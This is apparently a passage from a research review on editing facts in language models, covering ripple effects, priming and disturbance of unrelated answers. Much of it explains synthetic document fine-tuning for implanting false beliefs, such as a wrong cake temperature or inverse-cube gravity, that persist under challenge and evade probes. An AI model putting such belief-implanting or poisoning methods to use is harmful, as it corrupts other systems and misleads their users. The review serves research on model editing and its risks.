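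GPT-J did much better when it received the new fact as text. Zhong and colleagues built a system called MeLLo, which keeps edited facts in a separate store, as Mixture-of-Memories does. The model splits the question into parts, answers each part, and compares the answer with the closest stored fact. With only the facts for one question in the store, GPT-J got 85.9% of the questions about real changes right. With the facts for all 1,868 questions in the store, accuracy fell to 30.7%.

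How much reasoning aloud helps also depends on how well the model reasons. In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put the new fact in the prompt instead of the weights. Adding "Think step by step" lowered GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE's questions about invented changes from 67.2% to 59.3%, and made almost no difference for Vicuna 7B (20.6% and 20.0%). With five worked examples instead, accuracy rose to 81.7% for GPT-J and 87.3% for Vicuna. The examples came from MQuAKE, so they probably also helped by making the form of the questions familiar.

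GPT-J and Vicuna are much weaker at reasoning than current models, many of which are trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such models might recover more of the consequences of an edited fact. Writing out the reasoning should help less with reversals, because the model still has to recall each new fact from what it already has. If the description of a film director doesn't lead the model to recall her name, it has no first step to write down.

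### Working out the consequences in advance

Developers can add inferences to the training data so that the model doesn't have to make them itself. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rewordings and reversals of each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set in the prompt and had it write inferences that linked one document to the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals to about the level reached with the training data in the prompt, and on the nonsense categories it often did better than that. The model may not have learned to reverse facts by itself, because the added data already contained reversed statements. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses the same idea on a much larger scale.

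For each direct edit, Huang and colleagues' method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, uses logical rules to list related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. It then searches for new values for all the changing facts together. One matrix can't easily map similar keys to very different values, so a penalty discourages such combinations. Another penalty limits changes that would disturb the facts meant to stay the same. If the new values don't produce the intended answers well enough, the method rejects the edit, which happened for 3.7% of requests in Llama 3 8B.

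They tested the method on 839 RippleEdits requests about popular subjects, applied in batches of ten. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | States the new fact | Logical generalisation | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Joint neighbourhood optimisation | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

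These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 scores. ROME scored 53.8% for logical generalisation, up from 22.0%, but in the new experiment every method also received the list of related facts and wrote them into the model. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model infers the consequences of a single added fact unaided. The scoring also included failed edits, and each edit had to still work after later ones, which may be why subject aliasing dropped from 100% to 58.2%.

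Even with this help, the best method failed on 28% of the logical generalisation questions. Errors in the lists probably explain only part of these failures. When the researchers checked the lists for 200 RippleEdits requests, they found wrong or conflicting entries in 7.5% of them.

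## What makes a model treat an added fact as true?

A model can state a new fact correctly and still abandon it as soon as someone questions it. To make added facts hold up better, researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents about a single claim. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

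### From one claim to 40,000 documents

To teach a model the false claim about baking cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is about 350 °F), Wang and colleagues start from a description of a world in which the claim is true and list its key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, turns each kind into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea, then criticises and revises every document. The model learning the claim then trains on the documents as if they were more pretraining text.

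Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the language model had written its first drafts without seeing the description of the false world, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Later tests by Slocum and colleagues also suggest that consistency matters, since documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim plainly. Realism mattered much less.

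The apparent reliability of the sources made no difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model treated the claims as true about equally often in all three versions. Someone weighing testimony would have trusted the well-known sources more.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, generating them from a larger number of different prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirectly related reasoning.

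The documents average about 500 tokens, so one claim takes about 20 million tokens. That is roughly one part in 750,000 of a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens, but these documents make up half of those in the fine-tuning run. The model typically starts treating the claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, used a similar budget of 20.5 million tokens across about 9,600 longer documents.

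Fewer documents can be enough if the model is trained on each one more often. For the more plausible claims, Slocum and colleagues could use substantially fewer different documents without weakening the model's belief, as long as they kept the number of training steps the same. For one implausible claim, however, training on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80% to 50%.

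The change to the weights can also be very simple. A rank-one LoRA, which has the same form as a ROME edit, worked poorly after one pass over the documents but well after ten. This kind of belief seems to need a lot of training but little room in the weights, as the capacity argument suggests.

### Testing belief with a cake recipe

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of adding a false claim to Llama 3.3 70B: synthetic documents, direct edits with AlphaEdit, and a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's message. For the prompt, they had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the best one. They tested 24 claims in four categories of plausibility:

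| Category | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the end of the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the end of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
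| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The first group of tests measured whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would matter. The researchers also asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better.

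Synthetic documents and prompts passed these tests for most claims, but AlphaEdit mostly failed them. The direct edits often implanted one part or consequence of a claim without the rest. Synthetic documents in English also changed answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, but the direct edits that Qin and colleagues studied rarely carried over to another language.

Two features of the scoring probably make the results look better than they are. The judge skipped ambiguous answers, so the scores leave out cases where the model hedged. The unedited model also agreed with many of the false claims about events after its training data ended. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so a false version in which nothing happened was more plausible given the training data.

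The difference between prompts and documents appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the false claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model with details from the invented world.

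Longer reasoning didn't weaken the beliefs much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of extending its reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced belief. In one answer, the model noted that 350 °F was common advice, rejected it, and still recommended 450 °F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

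Models switched between the false and true versions in at most about 10% of reasoning traces. Reasoning aloud therefore doesn't necessarily lead a model to check what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little reason to question such beliefs, so models trained to question them might behave differently.

Larger models were no harder to convince. Across several families with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief stayed level or grew with size.

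### What linear probes can show

Since a model could act on a claim without representing it as true, Slocum and colleagues also examined activations, the internal vectors that a model computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation h whether a statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training the probe sets the vector w and the number b but doesn't change the language model. The researchers trained the probe on general knowledge unrelated to the implanted claims, then applied it to statements about those claims. For the cake claim, success meant that the probe classified the 450 °F statement as true and the 350 °F statement as false.

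Models trained on synthetic documents and models given prompts both passed this probe test for most claims that weren't egregious. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, so passing the test is not enough to show a stable belief.

A stricter test looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. Suppose, for example, that true statements have activations near (1, 0), ordinary false ones near (−1, 0), and implanted false ones near (1, −3). A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns to use the first number and classifies the implanted falsehoods as true. A probe also trained on some implanted falsehoods can add half the second number to the first. The totals are 1, −1 and −0.5, so only the true statements are positive.

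For this test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 other claims that they did not implant. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. After synthetic document training, the probes still recognised most implanted falsehoods as false. The probes missed every one about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

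A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and one probe relied partly on features related to how normal a statement seemed. That probe may have detected the style of the documents as well as the falsity of the claims.

### Why claims against basic knowledge stay brittle

The original model's probabilities predicted fairly well which claims it would believe after training. Slocum and colleagues measured the log-probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training. This explained about 60% of the variation in belief on most tests, which roughly fits the argument from prior odds. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well.

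The same model can accept a claim in one context and reject it in another, which prior odds don't explain. After training on documents about inverse cube gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem. When Wang and colleagues showed it descriptions of both versions of the law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law. Across the claims they tested, belief in this side-by-side comparison was lower for less plausible claims.

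A likely explanation is that the documents add a new association without removing the old knowledge. The inverse square law is connected to much else that the model has learned about physics, and training on 20 million tokens cannot change all of it. A physics problem may activate the new formula, while a request to compare two theories also activates the facts that contradict it. A false claim about one golfer's decision conflicts with far fewer facts, so scrutiny reveals less evidence against it.

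Two other results fit this account. More documents kept increasing belief in egregious claims after plausible ones were already mostly believed. When Slocum and colleagues gave an already fine-tuned model a system prompt that also asserted the claim, belief in egregious claims fell significantly, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to the conflict.

These categories are rough, however. Wang and colleagues classed the cake claim as egregious, yet Qwen3-32B's answers continued to defend it. An oven temperature may be easier to change in a model than a law of gravity because less of what else the model has learned depends on it.

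### Documents labelled as false

A model can come to believe false claims even when the documents it learns them from are labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the invented world and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

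The model could interpret the notices. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But training on the documents still makes "450" more probable after a phrase about oven temperature, and nothing in the loss limits that increase to documents with a notice.

An instruction to pretend prevented belief much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt listed the false claims, called them false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer expressed the false beliefs. A similar instruction above ordinary documents prevented belief only in egregious claims, though it weakened belief in the others, as measured by the side-by-side comparison.

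Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The model may also have had little to learn, because it could predict the false replies from the prompt. This predictability can't be the whole explanation, since the longer notice also summarised the false claims and the model still learned them.

### Belief or role-play?

A model that is only pretending to believe a claim can also pass these tests. In an informal replication, an independent researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey spoiling, then told the original model to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests, higher than the fine-tuned model. The researcher concluded that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than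 crisp beliefs that can simply be checked, and that the tests fail to separate these tendencies from role-play.

Slocum and colleagues tried the same comparison. Their pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were doing something other than pretending. In the informal replication, though, similar challenges barely affected the pretending model. Whether scrutiny exposes role-play may therefore depend on the wording of the instructions.

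The replication also included a test in which the false claim conflicted with another goal. The model was fine-tuned on the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, and then had to answer users who planned to drink it undiluted. A model that was only playing a role should have warned them. The test was largely inconclusive because the model had apparently not learned the claim well. Other researchers have proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, training it to reject 50 of them, and checking whether it then also rejects the rest. If it still treated the rest as true, it would be much harder to argue that the model was only pretending to believe them.

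A model may also recall an implanted fact when asked but ignore it during tasks, as Højmark and Scheurer often found with their models. For example, a document describing European regulators' preference for defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites a piece of server software. Documents about that kind of software worked better. Whether such a model believes the claim has no single answer, so it is more useful to ask in which situations the claim changes what the model does.

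### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Adding a fact to a prompt is easy, but a model can easily attribute the fact to the prompt rather than treat it as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, therefore tried to combine prompting with training on synthetic documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then used the same part of the prompt for facts that had not appeared in training. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the fact without naming the prompt as the source.

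On simple questions, the original model met this standard in 9% of cases, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 facts, each tenfold increase added an average of about 10 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of accepting whatever appeared in the marked place, although the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts.

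The result was still weaker than that of training on documents about the fact itself, especially when a user objected twice. Facts dated after the end of the model's training data are usually the easiest to implant with documents, but this method implanted them poorly. The model had no information about such events and tended to attribute them to the prompt.

Further training with a reward for not mentioning the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from. So they also translated activations in the middle layers into the words most closely associated with them. A false fact in the prompt produced words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model, but in the trained models it did so no more than a true fact did.

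Their training also shows that a marker can limit a model's belief in what it learned to certain contexts. At the lowest of three learning rates, belief in the false facts rose only when the marked text was present, but at the two higher rates it also rose without that text. So whether a model learns "this is true" or "this is true in documents of this kind" may depend partly on how much each training step changes the weights.

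### When the fact becomes too prominent

Treating a fact as true also means leaving it out where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted in a model a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. The model then brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced these irrelevant mentions, as did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. Højmark and Scheurer sometimes left out both the web text and the tag because they wanted the fact to come up more often.

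The prominence is also visible in the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The differences contained information about the training material, including synthetic documents for false facts. An automated investigator with access to these differences identified specific details over 30 times better than one that could only question the model.

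Training a model on one false claim can also make it worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact did this less well than the original model, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability.

An informal experiment with two small Llama 3 models suggests that model size affects how far such changes spread. It used 40,000 documents for the cake claim and more for two other false claims, and estimated belief with linear probes. In the model with 3 billion weights, the estimated probability of the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and that of statements that would be more likely if the claim were true rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The estimates for unrelated control statements also changed. In the model with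 8 billion weights, the estimate for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the estimates for related statements hardly changed and those for the controls stayed largely stable.

This is weak evidence for a benefit of size, since each set had only 20 statements and each combination of model and claim had one training run. The larger model did no better on another measure. Its average gap between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. Training on mathematical reasoning also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so some of the reduction may come from training on an unusual kind of text rather than from the false claims.

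## Which other answers does an added fact disturb?

Training a model on a new fact can change its answers to unrelated questions. These changes are hard to find because no one can test every answer, and hard to predict because the affected questions may have no logical connection to the fact. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements they can take before training to predict how widely answers will change and which ones will be affected.

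### Priming by surprising texts

The text about vermilion and joy comes from Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 texts that Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated with the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true facts through fantastical stories to randomly shuffled words.

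The researchers trained a model on each text separately. In each batch of eight, the other seven places held either examples of instructions with responses (for 20 steps) or Wikipedia text (usually for 40). They then gave the model openings on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated a priming score:

S = average over openings c of P_after(keyword | c) / P_before(keyword | c)

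A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the score is a ratio, it can be very high while the keyword remains unlikely. It can also depend on very few openings. If the keyword's probability stays the same for nine out of ten openings and becomes 991 times as high for the other, the score is 100.

After training on the vermilion text, a model called even human skin vermilion. In some cases the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously given a high probability, such as grey for sand. But the main results are ratios, so they don't show what share of answers would become wrong.

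Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of each text that they could measure before training, including its length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Training usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001 and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and in Meta's Llama. Dividing by small numbers alone doesn't explain it, because all 110 texts for a keyword share the same test openings and therefore the same starting probabilities in the score.

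Priming also began quickly. When the researchers showed a text only once every 20 steps, three presentations were enough to produce the relationship between surprise and priming, though the text took up an eighth of the batch each time.

The effect was much weaker across themes. A text about a colour made its keyword only slightly more likely in sentences about countries or jobs. When the researchers trained the model on two texts with different themes at the same time, each text caused about as much priming as it did alone. When they put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, surprise predicted priming much less well, even though they told the model that the story was true and invited it to draw strange consequences.

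Sun and colleagues do not explain why surprise matters. One possible explanation is that a surprising keyword's probability has further to rise. Going from 0.00001 to nearly 1 is a gain of about 11.5 in log-probability, compared with 2.3 for a keyword that starts at 0.1, and the larger change might affect more contexts. If so, priming should increase as the model learns the text. Over the first five training steps, this happened in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma.

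### Two ways to reduce priming

If surprise causes priming, rewriting a text to make its keyword less surprising should reduce the priming. Sun and colleagues tested this with what they call stepping stones. In one of their texts, the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version mentions a bright red-orange before it names vermilion, which makes the word much more probable when it appears.

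They rewrote the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, to include stepping stones. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Texts chosen for their extreme scores would probably score somewhat lower in a second run anyway. But ordinary rewording and adding consequences of the claim both reduced priming less, so the stepping stones probably had an effect of their own.

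The second remedy, discarding the largest changes that training made to the weights, came from an unexpected result. After training, the researchers kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes, and the model still knew the text and still showed priming. When they kept the next largest 15% instead, priming decreased. So they reversed the usual approach, discarding the largest 8% of changes and keeping the rest. The median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before.

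These percentages refer to a ratio that equals 1, not 0, when training leaves the keyword's probability unchanged. If a score of 100 falls by 96%, the keyword is still four times as probable as it was before training. Both remedies also left the text well memorised, which here means only that the model still gave the keyword a high probability in its original context. The researchers didn't test whether the model could use the claim in other ways.

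### Errors in connected facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured wrong answers directly. They built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts that link 100,015 people, places and other entities. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept those they could confirm in Wikidata. They included only questions with one clearly correct answer, such as "What is the capital of France?"

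The researchers taught false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, to four models with 2 to 31 billion weights. The main text refers to a set of target facts, but the appendix implies that each run changed only one. For each false fact, the training data contained 150 differently worded questions with the false answer, 400 questions about distant parts of the network and 100 questions of other kinds. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these 650 examples in batches of four for up to eight passes, which gives up to 1,300 steps and 1,200 exposures to the false fact.

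They then tested facts one to five links away from the false one, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before training. In about 139,000 such tests, 36% of the answers became wrong. The rate was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma 4 31B. Similar names explain few of these errors. When the entities had nearly identical names, 64% of answers became wrong, but such pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

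In all four models, the most vulnerable facts were those whose answers, such as large countries, appear in many other facts. Zhang and colleagues call these facts popular. Their vulnerability is surprising because a model has probably seen popular answers more often in training. One possible reason is that a popular answer is often a good guess. If a model answers "the United States" mainly because many companies are American, a small change in how it guesses can make the answer wrong. The type of question may also matter, because questions that ask for a country tend to have more popular answers than questions that ask for a software developer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of question type from that of popularity.

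They also conclude that false facts with popular subject matter cause more errors elsewhere, though they describe the pattern as noisy in three of the four models. Their own figures for Qwen3.5-9B, from a later experiment with ten false facts of each kind, don't show it:

| Links from the false fact | Popular fact changed | Average fact changed | Rare fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 92.9% | 100.0% |
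| 2 | 85.9% | 67.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 74.9% | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 73.0% | 77.4% |

On average, changing a rare fact caused slightly more errors than changing a popular one. The overall flip rate in this experiment was about 80%, compared with 52% for the same model in the pooled results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### The missing control

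The flip rate hardly falls with distance in this table. When the false claim was about a rare fact, 77% of correct answers five links away still became wrong. Either the false claim disturbs answers about distant facts almost as much as answers about close ones, or the fine-tuning damaged the model's answers in general.

Zhang and colleagues included a test that could have helped decide between these explanations. They asked each model 50 unrelated factual questions and wrote that stable performance on them would rule out general collapse. However, the paper gives no score for these questions in its text or tables.

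The experiment also lacks a control run with only true facts, which would keep the same 500 other questions and number of steps but change the answer to the 150 target questions from "Lyon" to "Paris". If 30% of the answers still flipped, the false fact would account for only a small part of the reported 36%. A second control should teach the model a true fact it doesn't yet know, because training a model on an answer it already gives may hardly change its weights. The paper also does not say whether the models could already answer the 400 questions about distant facts, so a run may have taught a model many new facts besides the false one.

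Another experiment in the same paper makes general damage more plausible. The researchers trained models on 100 false facts at once and tested them on questions that shared no entity with those facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, about 90% of previously correct answers became wrong on each of two benchmarks. In Gemma 4 31B, 77% became wrong on one benchmark and 9% on the other. The number of false facts can't explain this difference.

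The scoring may also have raised the rates. An answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted name exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. If training made a model answer in longer phrases, a right answer could count as wrong. The researchers tested only questions that the model had answered correctly before, so a change in format could only add flips.

These problems matter less for the comparison between popular and rare answers. Both kinds went through the same training, so popular answers do seem more fragile under it. But without the control, we don't know whether they fail because of the false fact or would fail under any similar fine-tuning.

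The researchers' remedy, PopAnchor, adds a penalty when the model's probabilities change on a small set of questions with popular answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting random questions instead lowered it to 74.7%, and protecting rare ones lowered it to 71.6%. The protected questions came from parts of the network with no path to the false fact, so the improvement suggests that much of the damage was not specific to the false fact's neighbours.

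### Learning facts the model did not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it give more false answers about other things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar experiment with the kind of control that FACTPROP lacks. The 2026 experiment trained the model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions about facts it did not know, and tested it on other facts it knew.

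In the first one or two passes, the model learned the format of the questions, and accuracy on the test questions rose to 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The fall stopped once the model had learned them. When the researchers left out the unknown facts in a second run, accuracy stayed stable throughout. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to damage other answers, even over many passes.

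This control doesn't show whether the unknown facts do harm because they are new or only because they keep the gradients large. A model that already knows all its training facts soon reaches a very low loss, so later steps probably change its weights very little. The experiment also taught many facts together, so the 15-point drop is not the effect of adding one fact.

In experiments with biographies, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that models made more errors when everything they learned about one type of fact was new. The share of new facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole dataset. A single added fact could be an extreme case. If the training data contains 150 questions about a capital city, all with the same unfamiliar answer, and few familiar questions about other capitals, nearly everything the model sees about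 capitals is new.

That study also suggests a mechanism. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in a question, so the surrounding words influenced its answer more. This resembles priming, in which a model answers "vermilion" because the question asks for a colour, whatever the object, but no one has shown that the two effects have the same cause. Training on a few known facts near the end of the run restored attention to the name and greatly reduced the errors.

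*Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same kind of harm in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. It compares ways of training models only on what they already know, which is useful for teaching a format or a style but not for adding a fact. It also describes methods that could help with adding facts, such as limiting how far fine-tuning can change existing factual knowledge, or teaching the relevant facts through continued pretraining before fine-tuning.

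### Other facts about the same subject

Direct edits avoid some of these complications because they involve no other training data. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) went further by training small models from scratch on artificial facts, so that the researchers knew everything the models had learned. Each fact linked two of 200 entities by one of 50 relations. One network of facts had evenly spread links, while the other had a few entities with very many links, as in real collections of facts.

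The researchers used ROME to change one fact at a time and tested whether the model still gave its original answers to other questions. They also calculated the rank correlation between the number of links an edited subject had and the overall loss of accuracy:

| Network | Layers | Kept answers about the same subject | Kept answers with the same relation | Correlation of links and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
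| Even | 6 | 57.2% | 100.0% | 0.26 |
| Even | 12 | 39.6% | 99.8% | 0.32 |
| Even | 24 | 35.9% | 99.1% | 0.33 |
| With hubs | 6 | 47.6% | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| With hubs | 12 | 24.8% | 99.9% | 0.89 |
| With hubs | 24 | 16.5% | 99.8% | 0.94 |

After an edit changes one person's birthplace, the model gives the same birthplaces as before for other people, but it often gets the edited person's employer or language wrong. ROME's design makes these errors likely. Here the subject's name is a single token at the start of the question, so the edited matrix receives the same key whatever the question asks, and only later layers can separate the edited fact from the subject's other facts.

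The correlations in the network with hubs are high partly because subjects with more links have more facts to lose. If every edit destroys half of a model's facts about the subject, a subject with 20 facts loses 10 and one with 2 facts loses 1. The total loss then rises with the number of links, even if facts about hubs are no more fragile than other facts.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that when a subject's other facts failed, they tended to involve relations that the model represented as similar to the edited one. This held in all six models. They also concluded that facts fail more often when their answers lie close to many others in the model's internal space, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the differences were mostly small and went the other way in one model. Edits that moved the subject's internal representation further usually did more damage, though not in the largest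 model of the network with hubs.

The weakness seen with a three-token artificial language also appears in larger English-language models. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested pairs of edits with MEMIT in GPT-J. When the two facts were about the same subject, their keys were almost identical, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects were different.

Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods in GPT-J and found that they disturbed on average 65% of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same. Meng and colleagues found a drop of only 3 to 4 points among neighbours after a single ROME edit. The choice of test questions probably explains most of the gap. Meng and colleagues asked about other subjects, while Huang and colleagues also asked about other facts on the edited subject, such as a person's nationality after an edit to their team.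 AlphaEdit, which protects a large sample of existing knowledge, disturbed the most, at 71%. Errors were more common when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to the edited fact's key or to each other.

### Predicting disturbance from internal similarity

For facts about different subjects, one can try to predict the disturbance from how similarly the model represents them. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a simple measure called CLaRE:

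CLaRE(x, y) = cos(h_x, h_y)

Here h_x is the model's activation for fact x at the last token of the subject's name, in one of its middle layers. A score near 1 means the model represents the two subjects almost identically there, so editing one fact should also affect the other. The score is closely related to the overlap between keys that determines how far a ROME edit moves other values.

The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They edited one fact in each pair with five methods and measured how much the model's scores and the log-probability of the original answer changed for the other fact. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim, the comparison of gradients that Qin and colleagues introduced. CLaRE is nearly three times as fast as GradSim because it needs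 no gradients.

CLaRE would probably do less well on randomly chosen pairs. Baser and colleagues picked pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, and these are easier to rank than pairs in which nearly all effects are tiny. Their measures of disturbance also don't show whether an answer becomes wrong, because an increase in the probability of a correct answer counts as much as an equal decrease.

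CLaRE also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject if the questions begin with the subject's name. The activations at the end of the name don't depend on the words that follow, so CLaRE is exactly 1 for every such pair. Predicting which of the subject's facts will change would require a further measure, such as the similarity between relations.

Distance from the edited fact in a network of facts seems to be a weaker guide to which answers change. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, measured changes in perplexity on facts at different distances from an edit. A single ROME or MEMIT edit caused small changes with no clear pattern. After 50 ROME edits, perplexity rose sharply, and the rise for facts with no path to an edited fact was 65% to 72% of the rise for direct neighbours.

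The researchers argue that edits mainly affect facts with similar internal representations, and they built a second network that links facts by similarity. Their figures for ROME don't clearly support this argument. After 50 edits, unconnected facts in the similarity network were damaged slightly more than direct neighbours. By then the damage may have been too widespread for any measure of closeness to matter.

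### Surprise, connections and amount of training

According to the disturbance formula, whether a direct edit makes another answer wrong depends mainly on the size of the change, the overlap between the two keys and the old answer's lead. Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, so it doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the same three quantities should matter.

Surprise should mainly affect the size of the change, since the model has more to learn from a text to which it assigns low probability. Takahashi and colleagues' result on larger edits fits this, and so does priming in PaLM 2. The results for Llama and Gemma don't, because priming in those models did not increase with how well the model had learned the text.

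All facts about one subject are connected through similar keys, so an edit to a subject with many facts puts more of them at risk. The popularity of an answer in FACTPROP is a different kind of connection, so the two results don't confirm each other. If popular facts do cause more damage, it might be only because the model initially gives their false answers a lower probability than it gives false answers about obscure facts. Comparing popular and obscure facts whose false answers start with the same probability could test this.

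More training should make the change larger, but only until the model has learned the new facts. In the experiment with unknown facts, the damage stopped growing at that point. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model's knowledge of people it had already learned about collapsed before it had learned much about new ones, so stopping training early does not always prevent damage.

How far the old answer led its closest rival may explain why one false fact could seem to damage a third of nearby answers. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every correct answer's score by 0.5 relative to its closest rival, and only two answers are possible. Every answer that started with a probability below 62% would flip, while one that started at 99% would fall only to 98%. A mild disturbance could therefore cause many errors if the model had been unsure of many answers. A flip rate counts a narrowly preferred answer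 the same as one the model was nearly certain of.

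## Can an added fact change how the model behaves in general?

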